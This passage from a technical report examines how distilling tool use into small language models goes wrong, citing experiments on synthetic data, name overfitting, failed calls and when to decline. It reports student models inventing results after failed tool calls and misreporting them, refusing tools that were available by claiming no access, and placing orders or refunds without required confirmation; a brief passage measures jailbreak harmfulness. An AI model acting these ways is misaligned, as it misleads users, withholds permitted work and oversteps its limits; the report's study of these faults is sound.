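Most developers have few such records. In another experiment, closer to their situation, Zhu and colleagues added generated examples to about 2,000 real ones. On the question-answering task the students improved, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse when the generated share reached 80%. On the story task, adding more generated data made the students steadily worse. The KL divergence between generated and real data, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.01 for the questions and 2.5 to 3.0 for the stories. The stories' mismatch with real data probably caused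 the harm, even though the generated stories were more varied than the real ones. For tool use, a developer could use a few hundred real requests to check whether the teacher's requests are similar in length, wording and subject.

Using several teachers is another way to add variety. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had models of various sizes answer about 15,000 general questions that already had human answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on answers from one model, from four models, or from humans. The table gives each student's perplexity on unseen human answers. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 8 means that the student is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

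| Training answers from | 8-billion student | 70-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One small model | 11.04 | 6.88 |
| Four small models | 6.88 | 5.11 |
| One very large model | not tested | 5.71 |
| Four very large models | not tested | 4.86 |
| Humans | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Four sources beat one in every comparison. However, the single source was always a Llama 3.1 model, and for the smaller student it was the student itself before training. The smaller student's 11.04 therefore measures the effect of learning from its own output, not from a stronger teacher. The closest match to ordinary distillation is the 70-billion-parameter student trained on output from the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Its score of 5.71 is not significantly different from the 5.94 before training, so a single strong teacher did no measurable harm here.

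Schaffelder and Gatt also found that using more teachers can make a student less safe. They gave the students harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, and had another model rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 1.56 before training, 2.13 after learning from one very large teacher, and 2.94 after learning from four. They suggest that teachers with different ways of refusing may give the student conflicting signals. Their questions involved no tools, and perplexity on human answers is weak evidence of how accurately a model calls tools. A developer who mixes teachers for tool use should still test refusals before and after training.

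### Faulty shortcuts in the data

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected generated data to strengthen a model's existing bad habits. They studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models often take a shortcut and answer yes when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut fails on a pair such as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The HANS test consists of pairs designed to expose this kind of shortcut.

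The researchers made six starting models by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on between 0 and 391,722 human-written pairs. They trained another copy to write new pairs, then trained each starting model further on 18,020 to 73,080 of these. They expected scores on ordinary pairs to rise while scores on HANS fell, but only the model that started from 20,000 human-written pairs clearly showed this pattern. Human-written data usually raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than generated data did, but the gap was smaller than expected.

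They also built a deliberately biased set, in which every pair labelled "yes" fitted the shortcut and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy on pairs that contradict the shortcut towards zero. The shortcut did little damage in the ordinary generated data, where only 3.9% of the "yes" pairs fitted it, compared with 1.6% in the human data.

This matters for tool use because tool-calling data often has patterns without exceptions. Kovalenko and Redchych's public examples all contained a call, which makes them more like the deliberately biased set than the ordinary generated one. A developer can look for such patterns by counting how often each feature of the prompt occurs with each kind of answer. The experiment doesn't show how much damage a pattern will do at intermediate rates, and the team warns that other shortcuts may behave differently.

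### Model collapse

The best-known argument against synthetic data concerns repeated training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. According to Zhu and colleagues, performance declined over the generations because the rare cases in the original distribution disappeared.

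For example, suppose one request in 1,000 is about tide tables. A random sample of 1,000 requests will contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A model that learns only from such a sample will write these requests even less often, so the next model's sample is even less likely to include one.

Distilling tool use usually differs from this experiment. It happens once, so errors do not build up over generations. The student has already learned from a large amount of human text, and fine-tuning adds to that training without replacing it. The examples come from a more capable model, and running the tools can filter out some wrong examples, which brings in information from outside both models. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, likewise note that the collapse results mainly concern long sequences of training or the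 replacement of real data.

Alemohammad and colleagues also showed that a model can gain from its own text. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens that it had written without a prompt, and its scores on reasoning, mathematics and code rose, in some cases only temporarily. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, helped less. Text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B helped even less, and text from a Llama model often did harm, so a stronger source was not always better. However, none of this text contained tasks, so it could not show the student correct solutions, which are the main reason to use a strong teacher for tool use.

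Distillation still carries some risk of collapse. A teacher can miss rare cases in a single round, as the shortage of tools that change records shows. APIGen also feeds accepted examples back into its prompts, which could narrow the data over time even though the teacher's weights never change. Distilling each new student from the previous one creates the chain of generations in which collapse occurs.

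### Style and ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about distillation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters found the fine-tuned models competitive with ChatGPT, but on targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual accuracy.

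Later results on tool use support the exception as much as the warning. Liu and colleagues report that APIGen's larger student scored 40.4 on BFCL before training and 85.7 after. Part of that gain is style, because a model that writes its calls in the wrong format fails even if it chose the right tool. Style explains less of the result from Shi and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 7,000 GAIS examples and tested it on simulated retail customer service in τ²-Bench. The student completed 46.5% of the tasks, compared with 38.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version in the same mode. A student trained on the same number of ToolACE examples, most of them short and simple, completed none.

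All the tool datasets that Shi and colleagues tried lowered the student's scores on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, while most raised its scores on school arithmetic. This fits the 2023 warning, since examples of tool calls show the student how to work through a task but contain few of the facts that MMLU asks about.

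## Overfitting to tool names, formats and clean runs

Even examples that are correct, varied and well matched to the student can teach it a bad habit if some feature never changes. For example, if a tool always has the same name, the student can memorise the name and ignore the description.

The student can also overfit to successful tool replies. In most training data every call succeeds, because checks such as APIGen's execution check discard the calls that fail. The student has to copy values from each reply, such as the 80% chance of rain in Lyon, but never has to check whether the call worked. If the weather service then returns `{"error": "service unavailable"}`, the student may write a forecast anyway, because a forecast always came next in training.

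### A map service whose tools change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both habits with OpenAgent, a simulated map service that uses data on places in Beijing. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings so that no model could answer from memory. The service has 12 tools, most of which turn one piece of information into another, such as a name into coordinates or a phone number into a name. A program sampled chains of one to six calls, and a language model wrote questions from them. This gave 6,050 training examples and 880 test questions about other places.

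The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the examples with SFT for 800 steps. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and earns a reward, here mostly for the right answer and partly for the right format. They then changed the tools in ways that were not part of either copy's training. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

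| Change | What the model meets | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The tools from training | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| New key | Calls must use `arguments` where training used `args` | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Random name | `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `Tool_r6t7`, with the same description | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Trap | A familiar name has a new description that rules out its old use, and a new tool does the old job | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
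| Redirected tool | The tool returns an error that names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Empty reply | The tool returns nothing, but another tool would work | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Reversed dependencies | Tools need each other's results in the opposite order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New field | The same kinds of tool, but for medical facilities | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

For the random name, the trap, the redirected tool and the empty reply, Lv and colleagues changed one of three tools at a time, and the table averages the three results.

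In one version of the trap, `get_adult_cost_by_name` kept its name, but its description changed to that of a tool that calculates only a service fee. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, returned ticket prices. A model that chooses tools by their descriptions would switch to the new tool, but the SFT student often called the old one.

Small changes to a name could do more harm than large ones. The SFT student's score fell to 66.9% when the ticket tool became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, but only to 78.5% when it became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, with no trap. The student may have started to copy the similar name and then completed it as the one from training. In one transcript, the schema listed `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the student called `search_map_coordinates`, the name from training. After the call failed, it made up coordinates for the place and used them to calculate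 a distance.

The SFT student also handled tool replies badly. When the distance tool returned an error message that `mode=3` was now required, the student interpreted the new mode as swapping the roles of the two places and looked up a phone number. The RL student repeated the call with `mode=3`.

In the reversed-dependency test, a tool that had turned names into coordinates might now turn coordinates into names. The new order was in the tool descriptions, but both trained models often planned their calls in the old one. The RL student lost more than half of its score on this test, so practice with live tools did not prevent this kind of overfitting.

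The new key had almost no effect, and neither did changing the replies from `{"location": "116.35,40.22"}` to `{location is 116.35,40.22}`, which left the SFT student at 82.2%. These changes are mild, and the prompt spelled out the new key, so a student trained on one format might still fail to switch to a very different one, such as XML.

With random names, the SFT student lost 17 points and the untrained model lost 7, but the untrained model started from a much lower score. The losses were 21% and 24% of their respective scores, so fine-tuning did not make the model depend more on meaningful names in general. The trap lowered the SFT student's score by 39% and the untrained model's by 29%, and reversed dependencies lowered them by 52% and 31%. Fine-tuning did the most harm where the student had to give up a particular name or order that it had learned.

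Lv and colleagues also made some tasks impossible by having a necessary tool fail with no alternative. A language model then judged whether each answer admitted the failure. The untrained model admitted it in 12.2% of cases and the SFT student in 0.2%. After one such error, the SFT student reported that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The RL student noticed the error in many cases, but often gave an answer anyway. In one case, it suggested assuming a distance of about 10,000 metres.

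The team repeated part of the experiment with a real driving-distance service from the map provider Amap and found the same patterns, so the simulation alone does not explain them.

### Whether longer training makes it worse

Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues, but their summary table seems to contradict this. On the trap test, the accuracy gap is −29.8 for the untrained model, −67.7 after 200 steps of SFT and −50.4 after 800 steps, so the gap is widest early in training.

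These gaps are percentages of each model's own score with unchanged tools, not percentage points. They also cover only the trap for the ticket-price tool, where the SFT student did worst. The detailed results for that tool show what happened:

| SFT steps | Score, tools unchanged | Score on the trap | Share of score lost | Calls to the old tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 29.8% | 1.6% |
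| 200 | 65.6 | 21.1 | 67.7% | 37.9% |
| 400 | 80.8 | 37.3 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| 600 | 81.6 | 39.8 | 51.3% | 23.8% |
| 800 | 82.3 | 40.8 | 50.4% | 23.4% |

In the first 200 steps, the student more than doubled its score on ordinary questions but barely improved on the trap. After that, both scores rose. The habit of calling the old tool appeared early and then weakened, but never fell back to its initial level.

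Some of the team's other figures seem to show a steady decline because they divide by a shrinking number. When the distance tool had a random name, 13.8% of the SFT student's calls were invalid at 200 steps and 9.5% at 800. With unchanged tools, the invalid share fell from about 3.4% to 0.1%. The ratio between the two rates rose from 4 to 74, even though both rates fell.

The claim of a decline fits the RL student better. Its trap score for the ticket-price tool rose from 44.2% to 64.3% during training, but the share of its score it lost grew from 18% to 30%.

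The results show that SFT made the student depend on familiar names, but not that longer training increased this dependence. The student was most fragile at step 200, so stopping early would not have helped.

### Failed calls and reworded commands

An ordinary test can miss this damage. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks and replaced the reply to the first call with a temporary failure, such as a timeout. A model got credit if it then made the correct call. They compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on clean examples. On undisturbed tasks, the original model scored 60.8% and the fine-tuned copy 59.8%. After a failed call, the original scored 37.1% and the copy 2.1%.

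Fine-tuning did not make the same model easier to mislead with names. In another group of tests, Zhou and colleagues added a wrong tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, although its description listed a higher cost. The untrained model lost 44.6 points and the fine-tuned one 44.3. Small models can therefore be strongly biased towards attractive names before any tool-use training.

Fu, He and colleagues (2025) tested in *AgentRefine* whether students had memorised the wording of commands. They used Alfworld, a text game in which a model does household tasks with commands such as "go to" and "take". They compared three models that all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Agent-FLAN and AgentGym had trained on records from Alfworld, while AgentRefine had trained only on invented environments. The team reworded the commands in the instructions and adjusted the game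 to accept the new wording. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Wording | Untuned Llama 3 Instruct | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "clean … using" for "clean … with" | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "move to" for "go to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "from … take …" for "take … from …" | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
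| No space between an item's name and its number | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

Changing "with" to "using" in three commands cut Agent-FLAN's success by more than two thirds, to about the level of the untuned model. Agent-FLAN also repeated actions from Alfworld in SciWorld, a game about science experiments, where it tried to visit a drawer and a countertop that did not exist.

Fu and colleagues' published averages make the two models look more fragile than these rewordings do, because the averages include a fifth "perturbation", in which they retrained each model without the Alfworld records. Success fell to 1.5% and 5.9%, but this test measures how much the models depended on those records, not how they respond to a change of wording.

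AgentRefine's scores were steadier because it had no Alfworld wording to memorise. Fu and colleagues credit its training on records in which a model makes mistakes and corrects them. However, when they left out those corrections in a smaller experiment, average success across the original and reworded games was 48.8%, compared with 48.5% with the corrections. Halving the data lowered average success to 31.0%. The amount and variety of the data probably mattered more to this kind of robustness than the corrections did.

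### Hiding the names during training

The most direct way to stop a student from memorising names is to change them during training. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, function masking, in *Hammer*. They had noticed that xLAM models, which were trained for tool calling, did well on some benchmarks and badly on others. When they replaced the function and parameter names in one test with random strings, the score of a 1-billion-parameter xLAM model dropped sharply, although the descriptions still contained all the necessary information.

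Function masking replaces the names of functions and parameters with random strings, changes the default values and moves them into the descriptions, and rewrites the target call to match. Here is the weather tool with fuller descriptions and an added parameter for units, before masking:

```json
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city and date.",
 "parameters": {
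   "city": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city."},
   "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD."},
   "units": {"type": "string", "description": "Temperature scale.",
             "default": "celsius"}}}
```

After masking, it might look like this:

```json
{"name": "q7Lw2x",
 "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city and date.",
 "parameters": {
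   "aK3": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city."},
   "zP9": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD."},
   "mT4": {"type": "string",
           "description": "Temperature scale. Default: fahrenheit."}}}
```

The target for the question about Lyon changes too:

```json
{"name": "q7Lw2x", "arguments": {"aK3": "Lyon", "zP9": "2027-03-12"}}
```

A student that writes `get_forecast` from memory now has a high loss on this example. It can lower the loss only by finding the right description and copying the string next to it.

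Masking names works only if the descriptions are good enough. In the shorter schema for `find_trains` near the start of this report, `origin` and `destination` are both plain strings without descriptions. If a developer masked their names, the student would have to guess which was which. Developers therefore need to complete the parameter descriptions before they mask anything.

Lin and colleagues compared their recipe with xLAM on five tests that differ from the training data. Both recipes start from DeepSeek-Coder models and use the same 60,000 APIGen examples. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's calls that were right with the share of the required calls that it made. Counting both functions and arguments, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9 and xLAM's averaged 67.7. The gap was widest on Nexus Raven, at 83.4 to 57.5. However, their recipe also added 7,500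 examples in which no tool fits the request, so masking may not account for the whole gain.

In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one tool dataset and masked different shares of the examples. With more masking, the student improved more slowly on tests from the same dataset but did better on a different benchmark. A developer who expects new tools therefore has more reason to mask names than one whose tools will never change.

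*ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also tested masking, but on the training data of a separate model that scores each part of a call while a student writes it, so that a search can drop bad calls early. With this scoring model, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 85.61 on four BFCL categories when part of the scoring model's training data was masked, and 84.90 when none was. In three of the categories, the gain was one or two prompts out of 200. This is weak evidence about masking a student's own training data, because the masked examples trained only the scoring model. BFCL also doesn't rename its tools, so it can't show the main benefit of masking.

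### Adding failures to the training data

Masking does nothing about clean runs. Lv and colleagues address both problems with Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), which is ordinary SFT on a mixture of clean and altered records:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \cup \alpha \cdot \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}$ is the original data, $\mathcal{G}$ is a program that alters records, and $\alpha$ is the share of altered records, normally 0.3. In a set of 6,050 records, 1,815 would be altered and 4,235 clean. The alterations are of three kinds, which the Lyon record can illustrate:

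- **Disturbed feedback.** The call to `get_forecast` returns an error saying that the tool has moved to a new name. The record continues with a call to the new tool and ends with the forecast.
- **Unsolvable tasks.** The call returns a fatal error, and no other tool can help. The record ends with the assistant explaining that it can't get the forecast.
- **Renamed tools.** A language model rewrites the names and descriptions in the schema without changing their meaning.

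The team trained students with one kind at a time to find out what each contributes. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy as a percentage of the score with unchanged tools, and the last shows the share of impossible tasks the student declined.

| Records added to the clean data | Trap | Redirected tool | Reversed dependencies | Impossible tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
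| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Disturbed feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of altered record mainly fixed the fault it resembled. A student trained on records with disturbed feedback learned to follow a redirection but not to give up when nothing could work, while one trained on records of unsolvable tasks learned to give up but not to follow a redirection. Lowering the share of altered records to 0.2 or raising it to 0.4 gave slightly worse results on all four tests.

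There are two reasons for some caution about the large gains. The figures for redirected tools and reversed dependencies don't match the team's detailed results, where the SFT student lost 51.8% of its score to reversed dependencies, not 28.0%. Some of the altered training records also closely resemble the tests, since both contain redirected tools and fatal errors, although the team generated the records without using the test's specific variations. The result for reversed dependencies is better evidence of a general improvement, because none of the added records contained a reversal.

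Lv and colleagues also don't report how the PAFT students scored with unchanged tools, so a developer can't tell how much, if at all, the added robustness lowers performance on ordinary tasks. After 200 steps, the PAFT student's trap score was 28.6% above the baseline. That figure makes sense if the baseline is the ordinary SFT student's score at the same step, in which case the PAFT student would have scored about 84% on the trap after 200 steps and 79% after 800.

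The paper contains no test for wrongful refusals either. Declining 99.6% of impossible tasks is only useful if the student still completes the possible ones, and a student could reach that figure by giving up whenever it sees an error. The results for redirected tools show that the PAFT student doesn't do this every time, because those tasks also begin with an error and it completed most of them. However, the errors in that test name the replacement tool. A harder test would give the student a timeout that a second attempt would fix, or an empty reply when another tool has the answer, and count how often it gave up. (A request that no available tool fits is a separate problem, which needs training examples of its own.)

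Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that students learn most from the kind of disturbance they will meet. They trained 3-billion-parameter models by RL and tested them with misleading tool names and descriptions. A model trained on clean examples answered 18.8% of these tasks correctly, one trained on typing errors, paraphrases and duplicate tools answered 23.0%, and one whose training also included misleading names and descriptions answered 30.3%. Training on disturbed examples also helped somewhat with failed calls, which were in none of the training data. Failed calls lowered the score of the model trained on clean examples by 31.5 points and that of a model trained only on disturbed examples by 23.1 points. The two models scored about the same on undisturbed tasks.

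Developers can also use the teacher's real mistakes in place of artificial failures. In AgentRefine, GPT-4o plays both the game and the player, makes some mistakes, and corrects them after seeing the game's reply. The mistakes stay in the record so the student can learn what to do after them, but they don't count towards the loss. In a weather record, the developer would keep a call with the date "12 March" and the error that follows, but compute the loss only on the corrected call and the final answer. When Fu and colleagues included the mistakes in the loss, success fell from 48.5% to 29.9% on Alfworld and from 37.1% to 23.2% on BabyAI, a navigation game.

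## Teaching the student when not to call a tool

A student that copies tool names faithfully and recovers from failed calls can still call a tool when it shouldn't. It can respond to a request in four ways: call a tool, ask for missing information, answer from what it knows, or decline because no available tool can help. The table gives an example of each for an assistant whose only tool is `get_forecast`, which needs a city and a date.

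| Request | Right response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Lyon on 12 March 2027? | Call the tool | The request supplies both arguments |
| Will it rain in Lyon when I visit? | Ask for the date | The tool fits, but a required argument is missing |
| What is the difference between drizzle and rain? | Answer directly | A small model knows this |
| How much rain fell in Lyon on 12 March 1985? | Decline | The tool gives forecasts, not past records |

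The 1985 request is a near miss because the tool matches its topic but cannot fulfil it. A student that calls the tool anyway may get an error, or it may get a figure that looks like a measurement and put it straight into the answer. A student that declines too readily is no better, because it turns away the first user as well. Training has to improve the student's judgement of when to call the tool, not just make it call less often.

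### The lean towards calling

Small models tend to call too often even before anyone distils tool use into them. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call. The models did well when a call was right and much worse when it was not, which left their overall accuracy between 55% and 70%. For example, when a Spotify request included neither a song name nor a device, a model called the tool instead of asking for both.

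The team looked for the cause inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that accompany calling and features that accompany holding back. Let $m$ be the average activity of the calling features minus that of the holding-back features. They then fitted

$$\Pr(\text{call}) = \sigma(\beta m + \beta_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

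If the features alone settled the decision, $\beta_0$ would be zero, and a model with equal activity on both sides would call a tool half the time. In all six models $\beta_0$ was positive. If $\beta_0$ were 1, for example, a model with equal activity on both sides would call 73% of the time. When the team shifted the models' activations to cancel this offset, accuracy on no-call prompts rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, with little loss of correct calls. They found the features using When2Call's test prompts, so the gain on other requests may be smaller.

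Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models averaged 80.2% accuracy on BFCL's irrelevance prompts, and open models' error rate reached 37.5%.

### Why data full of calls makes it worse

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a student starts a call with 95% probability when the tool fits and 30% on a near miss. If every training example contains a call, each one raises the probability of the token that opens a call, and the student can reduce its loss by calling more readily whatever the request. If its log-odds of calling rise by 2, the 95% becomes 99.3% and the 30% becomes 76%. The student improves slightly on the kind of request it trained on, but it now calls the tool on most near misses, which were missing from its training data.

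These numbers are invented, but the errors of real students fit the pattern. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on three datasets. On BFCL's 240 irrelevance prompts, the three models made 17, 11 and 6 mistakes, and every mistake was a call to a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas. The model that made 6 mistakes was trained on APIGen's data, which lacks examples where no tool fits, so call-heavy data does not always do much damage.

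In Santillana's experiment, further tuning on data that included tool-use examples removed most of a 600-million-parameter model's already limited ability to withhold tool calls. A student that learns calls from one teacher and ordinary replies from another can also drift in deciding when to call a tool, a problem that *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) examines.

### A student that refused its own tools

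Kovalenko and Redchych ran the most detailed experiments on this decision. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a label showing whether a call only computes something, reads data, makes a change the user can correct, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. The model does not normally see these labels. A scripted user answers the student's questions. After each task, a program replays the student's calls on a fresh copy of the data. It checks that the calls reached the goal and changed nothing else, and that the student asked the user before every irreversible action.

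A program also wrote the correct solutions for the office tasks. The team mixed these with public examples from Nemotron, ToolACE and Hermes. The first mix, which had 5,976 office solutions and 15,001 public examples, is the one mentioned earlier that cut the BFCL score for non-live calls from 88.0 to 31.4. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, still completed 99.4% of new office tasks.

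The student had mostly stopped using tools outside office tasks. It answered 374 of BFCL's 400 simple Python prompts without a call, although each prompt included one suitable function. The original model had called the function every time. In 255 of those 374 answers, the student told the user that it did not have access to the tool, even though the tool was in its prompt. In most of the others, it worked out the result in prose.

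The cause was a small part of the public data. About 780 Nemotron examples contained stock refusals, such as "I don't have access to tools that...". About 16% of all examples began without a call, and one kind of office task included an arithmetic question that the model answered in prose. The student seems to have extended these patterns to almost any request for a computation. The office tests did not reveal the problem because every request in them either needed a call or was plainly off topic.

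The researchers then removed 1,751 public examples with refusal templates, capped examples that open without a call at 5% of each public source, and dropped the arithmetic question. A student trained on this filtered mix scored 84.8 on non-live calls and again called a function on all 400 simple prompts. But the filter had also removed the examples in which declining was right, so the student's irrelevance detection fell from 88.8% to 75.0%.

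### Near-miss examples

Kovalenko and Redchych tried two ways of putting good examples of declining back. In the first, they removed the necessary tool from 299 of the 2,987 office tasks, and the right response became a short message naming what was missing. In the second, they built near-miss examples from public requests:

1. Take a request whose first answer was a call, and remove all the tools that came with it.
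2. Offer one to three tools from other examples that are close in topic, judged by the words in their names and descriptions, but leave out near-duplicates of the correct tool.
3. Give the request to the original, untrained model. If it declines, keep the example and use its answer as the training target.

The original model declined 3,831 of 6,000 candidates. Of these, 1,500 replaced other public examples and made up about 7% of the training data. The table compares the resulting students. Its second column covers the five kinds of BFCL prompt that need a call and have counts in the paper.

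| Training data | No call on prompts that need one (of 2,111) | Irrelevance prompts declined (of 240) | Live irrelevance prompts declined (of 884) | Irreversible calls without confirmation in an unseen shop (547 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33 | 213 | 713 | 7 |
| Unfiltered mix | 953 | 230 | 773 | 37 |
| Filtered mix | 31 | 180 | 656 | 24 |
| Filtered mix with missing-tool examples | 10 | 180 | 586 | 42 |
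| Filtered mix with near-miss examples | 20 | 215 | 685 | 64 |

The unfiltered student has the best irrelevance scores only because it refuses nearly everything. Filtering fixed its calls, but the filtered student made 33 more wrong calls than the original model on the 240 irrelevance prompts.

The missing-tool examples did not help on these prompts. In those examples the student could decline whenever no listed tool looked relevant, while BFCL's irrelevance prompts usually include a plausible tool. The examples did raise success from 19% to 58% on a similar problem in the office, where a user asked for a reply to an email from someone who had never written.

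The near-miss examples brought the student back to the original model's level on the 240 prompts. Across both sets of irrelevance prompts, filtering had reduced the number of correct refusals by 90, and the near-miss examples restored 64 of them. The student also missed fewer necessary calls than the original model, so it had not become too reluctant to call tools.

Because the original model writes the targets, the method needs no teacher, and it discards most cases in which an offered tool might serve the request. It also limits what the student can learn, because all the examples are near misses that the original model already recognised, and training on them mainly reinforces its existing judgement. A model that starts with poor judgement would probably need a stronger model to write the refusals. Kovalenko and Redchych tested the near-miss recipe only on the 4-billion-parameter model,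 which started with good judgement.

### The price in confirmations

The last column of the table comes from a simulated online shop with 17 tools that none of the students had trained on. Some of these tools pay for an order, cancel one or request a refund, and the system prompt tells the student to confirm before doing anything irreversible. The original model took an irreversible step without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks, the filtered student 24 times and the near-miss student 64 times.

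On the office tasks, training had the opposite effect. The original model made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, and the first trained student made none. The students learned to ask before using the office tools, but with new tools they asked less often than before training. In some conversations, a student placed an order again when the user objected to the wording of its answer.

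The near-miss student succeeded on 5% of refunds for delivered orders, compared with 86% for the filtered student. On purchases it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 32% for the filtered student and 75% for the original model. Over all the shop tasks, the near-miss student succeeded 73.9% of the time, about the same as the original model's 74.4%, while the filtered student reached 82.6%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between suitable and unsuitable tools sharpened the student's choice between declining and calling a tool, and that the student then skipped the question that should come between them.

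They also wrote each tool's effect into its description, for example that a call is irreversible, and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

Students also had trouble asking for clarification. In some of the harder office tasks, two contacts had the same first name, and the right response was to ask which one the user meant. The original model and all the students failed all of these tasks. When scheduling a meeting, the first student invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 cases. The training data included requests that left out the time of a meeting, but none with an ambiguous name. On BFCL's conversations with a missing parameter, the filtered student improved from 15.5% to 22.5%, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had learned to ask. This is weak evidence because of the scoring flaw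 that Liu and Han found, which lets a student that guesses score as well as one that asks.

Each of the main students was trained only once, so the confidence intervals account for chance in the choice of prompts but not in training. The filtered and near-miss students differ by 35 refusals, which is too many to be explained by the choice of prompts, but a second training run could still change the difference. Santillana's two runs with different seeds show how unstable this behaviour can be. Programs wrote the office and shop requests from templates, which real users don't follow, and none of the models has more than 4 billion parameters.

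### Smaller models lose more

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same filtered mix. It declined to call a tool on 195 of the 240 irrelevance prompts before training (81.2%) and 85 after (35.4%). On the live prompts, the share it declined fell from 73.4% to 23.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model's rates had dropped by 14 and 7 percentage points on the same two tests.

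Missing-tool examples restored only 20 of the smaller model's 110 lost refusals. They also cut Falcon3-3B's calls from about six per shop task to almost none and halved its success rate on those tasks to 17.4%. Because the effect varies so much between small models, a developer has to repeat the test for each student.

A model with half a billion parameters can end up calling a tool almost always or almost never. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026) built a model of this size from scratch and tested it on 150 BFCL prompts per category. Trained on public tool calls, it got 22.7% of simple calls right and withheld a call on 15.3% of irrelevance prompts. When multi-turn records made up 21% of the training data, it withheld a call on 90.7% of irrelevance prompts but got only 0.7% of simple calls right (one prompt). They think the model learned from the written summaries in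 those records that an assistant's turn is usually prose.

They force a call whenever the prompt includes tools by starting the model's reply with the opening bracket of a call. This suits a booking form only if another program first removes the requests that no tool can serve. The model's calls were poor to begin with, so a better-trained model of the same size might not require such a stark choice.

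### When a broken format looks like caution

Before training, another of Kovalenko and Redchych's models, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, scored 100% on BFCL's irrelevance prompts and 0% on every category that needs a call.

The official decoder found no calls in the model's answers. About 86% of the answers were prose, typically an explanation with the call written as Python code. The rest were JSON without the required markers, or calls with a doubled opening marker. On irrelevance questions, BFCL counts any answer without a readable call as a correct refusal, so the model scored 100 on that group and 0 on the other three, for an average of 25.0.

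The researchers then scored the same answers with a more lenient decoder that also accepts code, unmarked JSON and doubled markers.

| Phi-4-mini | Non-live calls | Live calls | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, official decoder | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Untrained, lenient decoder | 24.7 | 39.2 | 87.5% |
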